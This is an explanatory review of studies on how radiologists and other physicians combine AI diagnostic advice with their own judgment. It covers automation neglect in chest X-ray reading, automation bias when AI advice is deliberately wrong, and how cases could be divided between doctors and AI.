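The main analysis covers two broad findings. Airspace opacity is a cloudy area where the lung should be full of air, and cardiomediastinal abnormality is something unusual about the heart or the middle of the chest.

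### What the AI and the history changed

The AI had a higher AUC (0.85) than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that optimally combined the AI's estimates with the radiologists' own probabilities reached 0.88.

When the radiologists could see the AI's estimates, the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%. But their probabilities came no closer to the panel's verdicts on average, and they took 4% longer. Seeing the patient's history brought them 4% closer to the panel. In a survey afterward, only 16% called the AI inaccurate and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice, so open distrust doesn't explain much of the AI's failure to improve their accuracy.

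The average effect was flat because gains and losses roughly cancelled. When the AI put the chance of a finding below 20%, seeing the estimate brought radiologists' assessments closer to the panel's. With uncertain estimates, near the middle of the range, radiologists did worse than without the AI. There were too few estimates above 80% to say much about their effect.

The losses are surprising because someone who uses information correctly can't do worse on average by having more of it. She can always ignore the extra information. So the radiologists must have made some mistake in combining the AI's estimate with their own.

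### Two errors in combining evidence

The model that Agarwal and colleagues use to find the mistake works with odds instead of probabilities. A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that evidence is when the finding is present than when it is absent. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the model then gives each part a weight:

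log(odds after seeing the AI) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's estimate) + d × log(odds from her own reading)

A perfect reasoner has b = d = 1 and uses the right likelihood ratio. The first error is to give the AI too little weight relative to one's own view (b < d). Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, a form of under-reliance that is quantified here.

The second error is to use the wrong likelihood ratio. The radiologist and the AI assess the same image, so if a faint shadow made her suspicious, it probably raised the AI's estimate too. The estimate then gives her less new information than it would give someone who hadn't seen the X-ray. If she treats it as independent evidence, she counts the shadow twice. She should use the likelihood ratio that applies given what she already knows.

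In a hypothetical example, a radiologist thinks a finding is 30% likely, and the AI's estimate has a likelihood ratio of 6 on its own. Because she and the AI have picked up some of the same evidence, the correct ratio for updating her judgment is 2.

| How she uses the estimate | Calculation | Her new probability |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight, as if independent | 0.43 × 6 = 2.57 | 72% |
| Weight of 0.4, as if independent | 0.43 × 6^0.4 = 0.88 | 47% |
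| Full weight, allowing for the overlap | 0.43 × 2 = 0.86 | 46% |

The right answer is 46%. A radiologist who makes both errors gets 47%, because giving the AI too little weight almost offsets counting the shadow twice. If she gave the AI full weight but still treated it as independent, she would get 72%.

She can't count on the errors canceling, though. If the AI's estimate rests entirely on something she missed, the ratio really is 6 and the right answer is 72%, so her 47% is 25 points too low. That is still closer than 30%, but she has ignored most of the AI's evidence. If the estimate rests only on what she saw herself, the true ratio is 1 and she should stay at 30%, so 47% is too high.

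Treating the AI's estimate as independent of her own can even push a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of X-rays show some finding, she estimates a 70% chance that this one does, and the AI estimates 30%. She raises her probability because 30% is three times the usual rate. But the AI would normally give a higher estimate than 30% to an X-ray that looks this suspicious to a radiologist, so she should have lowered her probability.

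The researchers estimate that the apparent evidence pointed the wrong way in 22.5% of radiologists' assessments, and in those cases the AI moved their probabilities 4 percentage points further from the panel's verdict. In another 25%, the apparent evidence pointed the right way and was no stronger than the true evidence, and their probabilities moved almost 10 points closer. In the rest, the apparent evidence pointed the right way but was too strong, and their probabilities ended up 3 points further away. Weighted by how common each situation was, the three effects average nearly zero.

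*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) has since presented a general theory of this kind of overlap. In its model, too, people treat AI advice as independent of what they know. Whether the advice helps or impairs them depends on the overlap and on how capable the AI is.

### How well the model fits

Because nobody can observe everything a radiologist noticed in an image, Agarwal and colleagues used the probabilities she gave without the AI as a stand-in. They trained a machine-learning model to estimate how likely each finding was given both her probabilities and the AI's. This let them compare what she reported after seeing the AI's estimate with what she should have reported.

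In the version that fit best, radiologists treated the AI as independent, with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. A radiologist with those weights would reach an estimate of 43% in the example above. Versions in which radiologists allowed for the overlap fit much worse, with misfit scores of 29 and 32, compared with 3 for the best-fitting version.

Under-weighting the AI's estimate could not alone have produced the losses that occurred when that estimate was uncertain, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the correct answer. Fear of lawsuits also doesn't explain the results well. It might make radiologists willing to raise a probability but never to lower one, yet these radiologists lowered theirs when the AI's estimate strongly indicated that a finding was absent.

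The researchers registered the experiment in advance but not the procedure for fitting and comparing these models, which gave them some freedom in choosing it. The weights also describe the group as a whole, but individual radiologists varied a lot, and 48% of them did better with the AI.

### Why few cases should go to the pair

Agarwal and colleagues next work out whether the AI alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the AI's estimate should decide each case. They count a radiologist's time as costing $10 and the AI's as costing nothing. From the radiologists' recommendations about treatment, they infer that the typical radiologist considers a false alarm half as bad as a miss. They don't know what a miss costs in dollars, so they try a wide range of values.

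If missing an airspace opacity costs less than $100, the AI should decide nearly every case. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more of the cases, up to 51%, and in most of those they should work without the AI's estimate. The most accurate division of cases reduces errors and saves $4.90 per case compared with having radiologists read every case unaided.

When the AI is confident that a finding is absent, its estimate makes radiologists more accurate, but they follow it only partly and remain less accurate than the AI alone. They are also no faster with the estimate, so including them costs money and gains nothing. When the AI's estimate is uncertain, radiologists are more accurate than the AI, and seeing the estimate makes them less accurate.

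This conclusion depends on the radiologists' mistakes in combining the evidence. If they combined it perfectly, they should see the AI's estimate in every case they decide, and the AI alone would decide only the cases where they couldn't improve on its estimate enough to justify their time. Agarwal and colleagues say their recommendation holds unless somebody can correct these mistakes, but they didn't test whether training could.

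The calculation also handles one finding at a time. After an AI rules out airspace opacity, a radiologist may still have to open the X-ray to check the heart, which reduces the saving. Radiologists might also behave differently if they knew that the AI had already handled the easy cases.

### Who benefits from the AI

If AI helps some radiologists and hurts others, hospitals would want to know which ones it will help. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Feiyang Yu and colleagues, including the four researchers behind the original experiment, looked for ways to predict this. They used data from 140 of the radiologists and all 15 findings for which the AI gave estimates. They measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the panel's average, on a scale from 0 to 100.

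In Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?*, Pranav Rajpurkar says of radiologists using AI that "some are helped while others are hurt by it". The AI's effect ranged from increasing one radiologist's error by 1.3 points to reducing another's by 1.4 points. These changes are noticeable, since unaided errors ran from about 6 to 14 points. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal, the range was much wider, from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better.

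Yu and colleagues tested whether years of experience, specialization in chest radiology or earlier use of AI tools predicted which radiologists would benefit from the algorithm's estimates, and none did. The radiologists varied widely in all three. Rajpurkar (2024), in *Reporting Summary*, reports a range of 1 to 45 years of experience and, among the 136 who answered the survey, 35 chest specialists and 73 people who had used AI before. A model that combined all three did no better. The group predicted to gain less improved by 0.09 points, and the group predicted to gain more improved by 0.07.

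One plausible reason is that experienced radiologists make fewer mistakes for the AI to fix but may be better at noticing when it is wrong. Whatever the explanation, a hospital can't assume that its junior staff will gain the most from the tool.

Radiologists' unaided accuracy was also a poor predictor of how much the AI helped them. Yu and colleagues found a strong link when they used the same unaided readings to judge skill and to measure improvement, but the link was no longer significant when they measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another. The first method is misleading because a radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of cases will look weak, and will probably do better on a second reading even without the AI's help.

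This statistical effect might also partly explain why Agarwal and colleagues found that the AI helped radiologists who had been unsure about a finding and hurt those who had been confident it was absent. A radiologist who was confident and right on her first reading can hardly improve on her second, so chance differences between the two readings will mostly look like harm. The result that radiologists do worse when the AI's estimate is uncertain doesn't have this weakness, because it comes from sorting cases by the AI's estimate instead of the radiologist's.

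The accuracy of each estimate mattered more than which radiologist received it. Estimates within 20 points of the panel's reduced radiologists' errors by 0.7 points on average, while those more than 80 points off increased them by 17, though the second figure comes from only 371 assessments. Radiologists apparently couldn't always recognize a bad estimate. Experiments with deliberately false advice test this more directly.

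Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, thinks that accuracy does affect how much radiologists gain from AI, once their self-knowledge is taken into account. He reanalyzed the data from all 227 radiologists and measured the gap between each one's average confidence and actual accuracy. Less accurate radiologists gained more from the AI than others with similar gaps, and radiologists with smaller gaps gained more than others who were equally accurate. Because the more accurate radiologists also tended to have smaller gaps, the two effects partly offset each other when researchers look at accuracy alone.

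The effects are small, about half a percentage point of extra improvement for a typical difference in either trait. Neither is significant in a subset of 140 radiologists meant to match the sample Yu and colleagues used, and the effect of self-knowledge isn't significant under another common measure of it. The AI's overall benefit in Martin's analysis is also small, with accuracy rising from 90.1% to 90.6%. Those percentages are higher than the 73% of treatment decisions that matched the panel in the original study because Martin uses an easier test, checking whether a radiologist's probability fell on the correct side of 50% for each of 15 findings.

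### A different account of how people change their minds

The log-odds model predicts that advice will move undecided people the most, because multiplying the odds changes a probability a lot near 50% and very little near 0% or 100%. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, found the opposite in a non-medical online experiment with 377 Americans.

Participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the chance that each person was over 21. They then saw an "AI Assistant" recommendation that the person was more likely over or under 21, and could revise their estimate. The AI was right 76% of the time. Participants were right 62% of the time before seeing its recommendation and 66% afterward, so they would have done better by always following it. They left their estimate unchanged in 79% of the 60,252 pairs of estimates.

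Participants changed their minds mostly because the AI contradicted something they felt sure of. Those who put the chance that a person was over 21 at 10% or less, and then heard that the person probably was, raised their estimate from an average of 2.5% to 32%. Someone who gave the recommendation full weight and treated it as independent would move from 2.5% to only about 7%. Participants who started between 40% and 50% raised their estimate by about 8 points, while the same calculation gives a rise of more than 20.

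A simpler rule from Kovach and colleagues describes this behavior better. Under this rule, participants keep their estimate if the recommendation agrees with them and move part of the way toward 50% if it disagrees. The best-fitting step is 56% of the way, which would move a participant from 2.5% to 29%. This rule captured 91% of the predictable variation in people's revisions, compared with 42% for the log-odds model. However, when the researchers sorted participants between the log-odds model and a more flexible version of the simple rule, about a third fit the log-odds model better.

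Kovach and colleagues then went back to the radiologists' data and found that, when the AI's estimate was fairly confident, radiologists also changed their own estimates most if it contradicted a strong opinion, and less if they had been undecided. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, which seems right, because the radiologists saw probabilities and it isn't obvious when a 70% estimate contradicts a 60% one. They were also reading each X-ray for a second time, so some of the large changes from extreme answers might have happened without the AI.

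If the simple rule is closer to the truth, a single weight of 0.26 averages radiologists' habit of ignoring an AI that agrees with them and their habit of being shaken by one that doesn't. The case for keeping radiologists and AI apart doesn't depend on whether it is, because Agarwal and colleagues based that case on how accurate the radiologists, the AI, and radiologists working with the AI had been, without using the model.

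### Designing the division of work

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2026, first released in 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky offer a way to find the best arrangement between people and AI without knowing how people think. They tested it on fact-checking, with online participants instead of experts. The participants judged whether statements were true or false with the help of probabilities from GPT-4o.

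The method needs one curve, V(x), which is how often people answer correctly when the AI tells them a statement has probability x of being true. If the AI's probabilities are well calibrated, the AI alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. So when x is 0.95, the AI alone is right 95% of the time. If, for example, people who see that number were right only 88% of the time, the AI should decide those cases itself.

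The researchers estimated the curve in one experiment, used it to predict the accuracy of five arrangements, and tested all five in a second experiment. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy. In the best arrangement, the AI decided the cases it was confident about, and people who were shown its estimate decided the rest. Hiding the estimate from them made no detectable difference. These results mostly agree with the radiology results, except that showing fact-checkers uncertain AI estimates did not harm their performance.

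The fact-checkers also gave the AI too little influence, but for a different reason. They responded to its estimates about as strongly as they should have, but put too much faith in their own judgment. The radiologists' weights suggest the reverse, since d was close to 1 and b was far below it. Training that fixes one problem might not fix the other, because radiologists may need to learn how accurate the AI is, while fact-checkers may need to learn that their own judgment is less reliable than they think.

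Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky used the same curve to estimate what would happen with a better AI. They replaced GPT-4o's estimates with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and assumed people would respond to any given probability as before. The best arrangement still left some statements to people, but it was barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

### Newer systems and real patients

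CheXpert is an academic system from 2019, although Agarwal and colleagues consider it similar to the commercial products that followed. It gave the radiologists only probabilities, without marking the suspicious area or giving reasons. It also couldn't use the patient's history, which was the only thing in the experiment that reliably helped.

Current general-purpose models accept text and images together, so they can take the patient's history into account. This would remove part of the radiologist's advantage over the AI. It would also give the AI more of the same information as the radiologist, so treating its estimate as independent evidence could become a more serious mistake. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to generative AI.

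Radiologists in the experiment also had no chance to learn from months of working with the same tool. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as it introduced an FDA-approved AI for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The study covered more than 100,000 scans of real patients. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Individuals again differed widely, with some rejecting half of the AI's positive results and others accepting nearly all of them.

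The falling rejection rate could mean that radiologists had learned how good the AI was, or that they had stopped checking it carefully. Patient mortality didn't change, while the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. Radiologists also sometimes diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged. In 54% of these patients' follow-up scans, the radiologist and the AI agreed within 30 days that there was no clot. The AI may have been right the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

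## Doctors given wrong advice on purpose

The AI in the chest X-ray experiment was rarely badly wrong, and nobody controlled when its errors appeared. Other researchers have deliberately given doctors wrong answers and counted how often they adopted them. Doing this with patients awaiting treatment would be unethical, so these studies use old scans, vignettes or invented diseases.

### Mammograms and a pretend AI

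Radiologists assign each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard score that helps doctors decide what to do next. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to categorize 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves, making the first 10 correct and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

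Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives each group's size and average experience with mammograms.

| Readers | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

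When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists with five months of practice did almost as well as those with more than ten years. When it was wrong, even the most experienced group got fewer than half right. The least experienced radiologists rated the AI's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2, which may explain why they followed the AI so readily.

The table doesn't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because nobody read the mammograms without suggestions. If, for example, the inexperienced readers would have got 50% right on their own, then the right suggestions raised their accuracy by 30 points and the wrong ones lowered it by 30, which together make up the 60-point gap.

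The ten correct suggestions at the start were meant to build trust. A system that is right 70% of the time, as this one was in the last 40 cases, would get ten in a row right less than 3% of the time. Readers who found the early suggestions sound had some reason to overrate the system, so carelessness alone does not explain their later deference.

The AI's high error rate also limits how well the results apply to practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, notes that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than systems in clinical use make. If the inexperienced readers' rates in the table apply to the last 40 mammograms, they got about 62% of them right. At the same rates, they would get 78% right with an AI that erred in 3% of cases. But the rates might change, because readers who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one, so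 each error could do more damage.

One trial with a real and much more accurate system found little harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists examined lung tissue with an AI that was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. In 12 of those 120 readings, a pathologist went wrong by adopting the AI's error.

Two small experiments, unlike Dratsch's, also tested readers without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 for the same scans without AI. Very experienced readers judged the scans unremarkable in 19 of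 30 readings both times.

The other experiment, which Sánchez describes, tested how readers perform when an AI misses a cancer. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The researchers tracked the readers' eyes, and according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time when the AI had failed to mark them. This kind of error may be harder to resist than a false alarm, because a missing prompt gives the reader nothing to evaluate.

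### The same advice from a machine and from a doctor

Doctors might follow a wrong suggestion because it comes from a machine, or because they tend to follow any advice that sounds competent. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tried to tell these explanations apart. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine in the United States and Canada. Each doctor saw eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. Two of the eight suggestions were wrong.

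Human experts prepared all the advice. The researchers told some participants that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. They described both sources as performing on par with experts.

Radiologists were about 40 percentage points less accurate with wrong advice than with right advice, and the other doctors were about 38 points less accurate. The source named for the advice made no significant difference to either group's accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but this didn't stop them from following it. So a survey of doctors' trust in AI may be a poor predictor of what they will do with its advice.

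Gaube and colleagues also counted the doctors who accepted both wrong diagnoses, and called them susceptible. They made up 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors, while 28% and 17% rejected both. Two cases are too few to show that some doctors are gullible and others critical, because chance could account for most of this pattern. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of accepting each wrong diagnosis, 25% would accept both and 25% would reject both. The other doctors accepted about 62% of the wrong diagnoses, and the same calculation for them gives 39% and 14%. Chance would also explain why none of the traits the researchers measured predicted who was susceptible.

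The scoring was generous to doctors who disagreed, because rejecting a wrong diagnosis counted as correct even if the doctor's own alternative was also wrong. As in Dratsch's experiment, there was no group without advice. Only the label varied. A real colleague would answer questions and admit to doubts, and doctors usually consult a colleague only after looking at the case themselves. The experiment shows that calling a written diagnosis "AI" doesn't make it more persuasive, but a real AI system might still influence doctors differently from a real colleague.

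### Physicians trained to question an LLM

One possible remedy is to teach doctors how AI goes wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The trial took place in 2025, and *NEJM AI* published it in 2026.

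Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference works. A random half of the physicians got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. Three doctors who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

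Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages probably understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation, because three of the six recommendations in the second group were sound. If both groups did equally well on those three vignettes, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points would mean a gap of about 23 points on the other three. Consulting ChatGPT was also optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups did so.

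The trial doesn't show that the training was useless because, as Sánchez points out, it had no comparison group of untrained physicians. Untrained physicians might have done much worse when given the same errors.

The gap could also be the ordinary effect of wrong information. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, gives its aim as measuring the extent of automation bias, but the two groups differed only in whether some of the recommendations were wrong. Physicians would presumably also score lower after reading a misprint in a textbook, and that would not be evidence of a bias toward textbooks.

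To distinguish between the two readings, a trial would need another group that got the same errors from a source other than AI, such as a senior colleague. If scores fell equally in both groups, the errors themselves would explain the gap, and any further drop with AI would be the effect of automation. Gaube and colleagues made this comparison for chest X-rays, and their result suggests that the errors themselves explain the gap.

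A group that worked without advice would also help, by showing which cases physicians would have got right on their own. Even then, a lower score among physicians given wrong advice wouldn't prove that they had checked too little, which is part of the definition of automation bias. A physician might look up a plausible wrong diagnosis, find some support for it and remain convinced. Researchers would have to record what each physician checked before accepting the recommendation.

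What might prevent a misdiagnosis depends on why physicians accept the wrong advice. If they trust machines too much, teaching them how AI fails could help. If they can't recognize a wrong diagnosis from any source, they need more medical knowledge or a better adviser.

### Traffic lights, warnings and explanations

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a remedy used during the decision. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. A random half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average of three LLMs from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval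 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial presents this as a nudge that directs physicians' attention to where it is needed. But the traffic light also gave them new information, because three other models had in effect assessed the recommendation. Some physicians may have checked their reasoning after seeing a red light, while others may have deferred to the light instead of to ChatGPT. The method is also well suited to planted errors, because a second model has a good chance of detecting a mistake that a person inserted into the first model's answer. When mistakes arise naturally, different models may make the same ones, and the light would then be green.

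Simpler remedies have a mixed record. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a warning reduced the bias participants picked up from a faulty AI while sorting tissue samples, but the participants were 175 university students playing clinicians. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammogram reading, found that trying to change radiologists' attitudes to AI beforehand made no significant difference to their errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized vignette study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations showing the areas the AI relied on did not remove the effect.

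Dratsch suggested three safeguards in a 2023 press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, but his experiment tested none of them. A system could show its confidence level, users could learn how it reaches its results, and hospitals could make sure that radiologists feel accountable for their own decisions.

### When patients' recoveries contradict the AI

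In the experiments so far, doctors never found out whether the advice had been right. In practice they often see how a patient fares, which should expose a bad system over time. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two online experiments with a total of 223 people who said they worked as doctors.

Each participant treated 60 fictional patients with an invented disease called Lyndsay syndrome. The screen showed only whether an AI had classified the patient as highly sensitive or not very sensitive to a new drug. The participant decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

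The AI's labels were unrelated to patients' chances of recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, participants rated how effective the drug had been for patients with each label, on a scale from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues define the correct rating as the difference between the two recovery rates, which makes it 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

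| Drug and label | Share of patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug, high sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug, low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, high sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

Participants in both experiments treated fewer of the patients with the low label and still thought at the end that the drug worked less well for those patients. In the first experiment, this would have harmed real patients. Each participant saw 30 patients with each label and gave the drug to about 10 fewer of those with the low label, so about 5 fewer of them recovered.

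Following the labels also made them harder to disprove. The average participant in the first experiment left only about 3 patients with the high label untreated, too few to show how such patients do without the drug. Among treated patients, about 19 of 27 with the high label and 12 of 17 with the low label would have recovered. These shares are about the same, but with so few patients a participant couldn't rule out a moderate difference. A participant who trusted the AI at the start could reasonably have kept some of that trust.

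The ratings in the second experiment are harder to defend. The average participant treated about 11 of the patients with the low label and left 19 untreated, and recovery was equally likely in both groups. Yet participants rated the drug at 47 for these patients. For patients with the high label, the average rating was close to 70 in both experiments, which is also the percentage of treated patients who recovered. A plausible explanation is that many participants reported this percentage and forgot that patients can also recover without treatment. People make that mistake without AI too, and Vinas and colleagues call it an illusion of causality.

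The gap between the two labels is therefore better evidence of the AI's influence than the high ratings are. But no participants were told that the same labels came from a human expert, so attributing them to AI may not have mattered. The team had earlier found the same pattern among ordinary internet users without describing the classification as AI-based. In the first of the new experiments, participants' attitudes toward AI had no detectable effect on how they treated patients.

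These doctors also had no other information to rely on. The disease was invented, there was no patient history, and they didn't know how the AI worked or whether anyone had tested it. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been a sensible response to this uncertainty. On a ward, doctors would know more about each patient, but they would see outcomes later and less clearly than on a screen that reports recovery at once.

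### Wrongful deference and wrongful refusal in the same people

An experiment that tests only wrong advice can't show whether doctors are too trusting in general, because they may also reject a lot of good advice. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, measured how often people accepted wrong advice and how often they rejected good advice. The study included 259 people in Sweden. Most were primary care doctors or trainees, and 73 were in the medical student group.

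Participants looked at 21 photographs of children's eardrums for 30 seconds each and decided whether the ear was normal, had an acute infection, or had fluid behind the eardrum without an acute infection. The distinction affects whether a child gets antibiotics. They then saw the same photographs in a different order, with probabilities from a fictitious AI. The probabilities favored the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for 3.

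Since everyone answered before seeing the AI's opinion, Hedman and colleagues could sort all 5,439 pairs of answers by who was right.

| First answer | AI | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,848 | 284 |
| Right | Wrong | 148 | 174 |
| Wrong | Right | 784 | 746 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 411 |

Participants who were right when the AI was wrong gave up their answer in 174 of 322 cases, or 54%. Hedman's index of automation bias is the number of correct answers they gave up divided by the number they kept, which is 174/148, or 1.2. Participants who were wrong when the AI was right still ended up wrong in 746 of 1,530 cases, or 49%. The corresponding index, called detrimental algorithmic aversion, divides those 746 cases by the 784 in which they ended up right, which gives 0.95. The same people made both errors, at similar rates.

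Some of these changes had nothing to do with the AI's advice. Even when the AI agreed with a right answer, participants switched to a wrong one 9% of the time, possibly because of carelessness or second thoughts. That is still much less than 54%.

The study's headline result is that accuracy rose from 64% to 75% after the AI's advice, but the counts give a rise to only 70%. The mismatch is in the photographs where the AI was right, so the number of wrongful refusals may be too high. The figures for wrong advice do match, but they come from only three photographs.

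The two indices can be turned back into shares for each level of experience.

| Experience | Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong | Stayed wrong when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 58% | 52% |
| Up to 5 years | 55% | 50% |
| 6 to 10 years | 52% | 43% |
| 11 years or more | 47% | 40% |

Experienced doctors kept more of their right answers than less experienced doctors did, and fewer of their wrong ones. This suggests that they were better at telling whose answer was right, since stubbornness alone would have made them keep more of both. The most experienced doctors' accuracy still fell from 56% to 36% on the three photographs with wrong advice. Hedman and colleagues say that wrong suggestions did not mislead these doctors, whose automation bias index was 0.9, but an index below 1 only means that they kept more right answers than they lost.

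### Why doctors defer in some experiments and hold out in others

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave the AI's estimates too little weight on average, while the doctors in this section often adopted wrong answers. These findings can both be true. A doctor who follows the AI in half of all disagreements, regardless of who is right, will look too trusting in an experiment that scores her on the AI's errors and too stubborn in one that scores her on its correct answers. The Swedish participants came close to this pattern. A doctor who takes advice will sometimes take bad advice, so some harm from planted errors doesn't show that she would do better by listening less.

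Case difficulty also matters. Without the AI, Hedman's participants were right about 67% of the time on photographs where its advice would be right, but only 41% of the time where it would be wrong. They therefore had less reason to trust their own judgment on the cases where they needed to disagree with the AI. Gaube and colleagues likewise found especially large gaps in accuracy between right and wrong advice on X-rays where the abnormality lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, which are known blind spots. Natural errors could be more or less dangerous than planted ones, depending on whether they occur on the cases doctors find hard.

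Experience usually protects against wrong advice, though not always completely. A scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow an AI's errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised accuracy by about 13 points both overall and among students.

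Confidence can also lead experts to dismiss good advice. *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* tested doctors on Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis. Non-experts were more likely than experts to fix a mistake after a correct suggestion. Reliance on AI can also vary with the type of clinician and the task. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations. The paper contrasts this result with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which dermatologists relied little on AI when classifying images.

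The form of the advice may matter more than any of this. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, an LLM system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages behind its answer. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and answered again. The researchers did not plant any of CORA's errors. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted CORA's answer in 64.3% of the cases where only CORA was right, and kept their own in 64.6% of the cases where only they were right.

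The second figure combines two very different results. When CORA was wrong and none of its citations seemed to support its answer, physicians kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one citation seemed to support the wrong answer, they kept theirs in only 8 of 23. A passage about the right disease can seem to support an answer when it doesn't. However, the physicians judged the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have been more inclined to see support. Chanda and colleagues didn't vary the quality of the citations at random, which would be needed to settle whether the citations themselves swayed the physicians.

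CORA's users and the Swedish participants committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, whereas Gaube's participants saw the advice along with the case. Answering first gives a doctor an answer to defend, but Hedman's participants still gave up more than half of their right answers when the AI contradicted them. These experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether the order made a difference. A fair test would randomly assign doctors to see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own.

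## Physicians using GPT-4, and a version rebuilt to compare opinions

Most of the AI systems described so far produce a score, a probability or a suggested diagnosis, which the doctor can accept or reject. With a chatbot, the doctor can also ask what else might explain a rash, or argue with the reply. By 2024 many American health systems were giving their staff access to LLM chatbots, often with little or no training in how to use them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether access to GPT-4 made physicians better at diagnosis. Access helped very little, although GPT-4 scored far higher than the physicians when it answered the same cases alone. Some of the same researchers then rebuilt the chatbot to compare its opinion with the doctor's.

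### Fifty physicians and six unpublished cases

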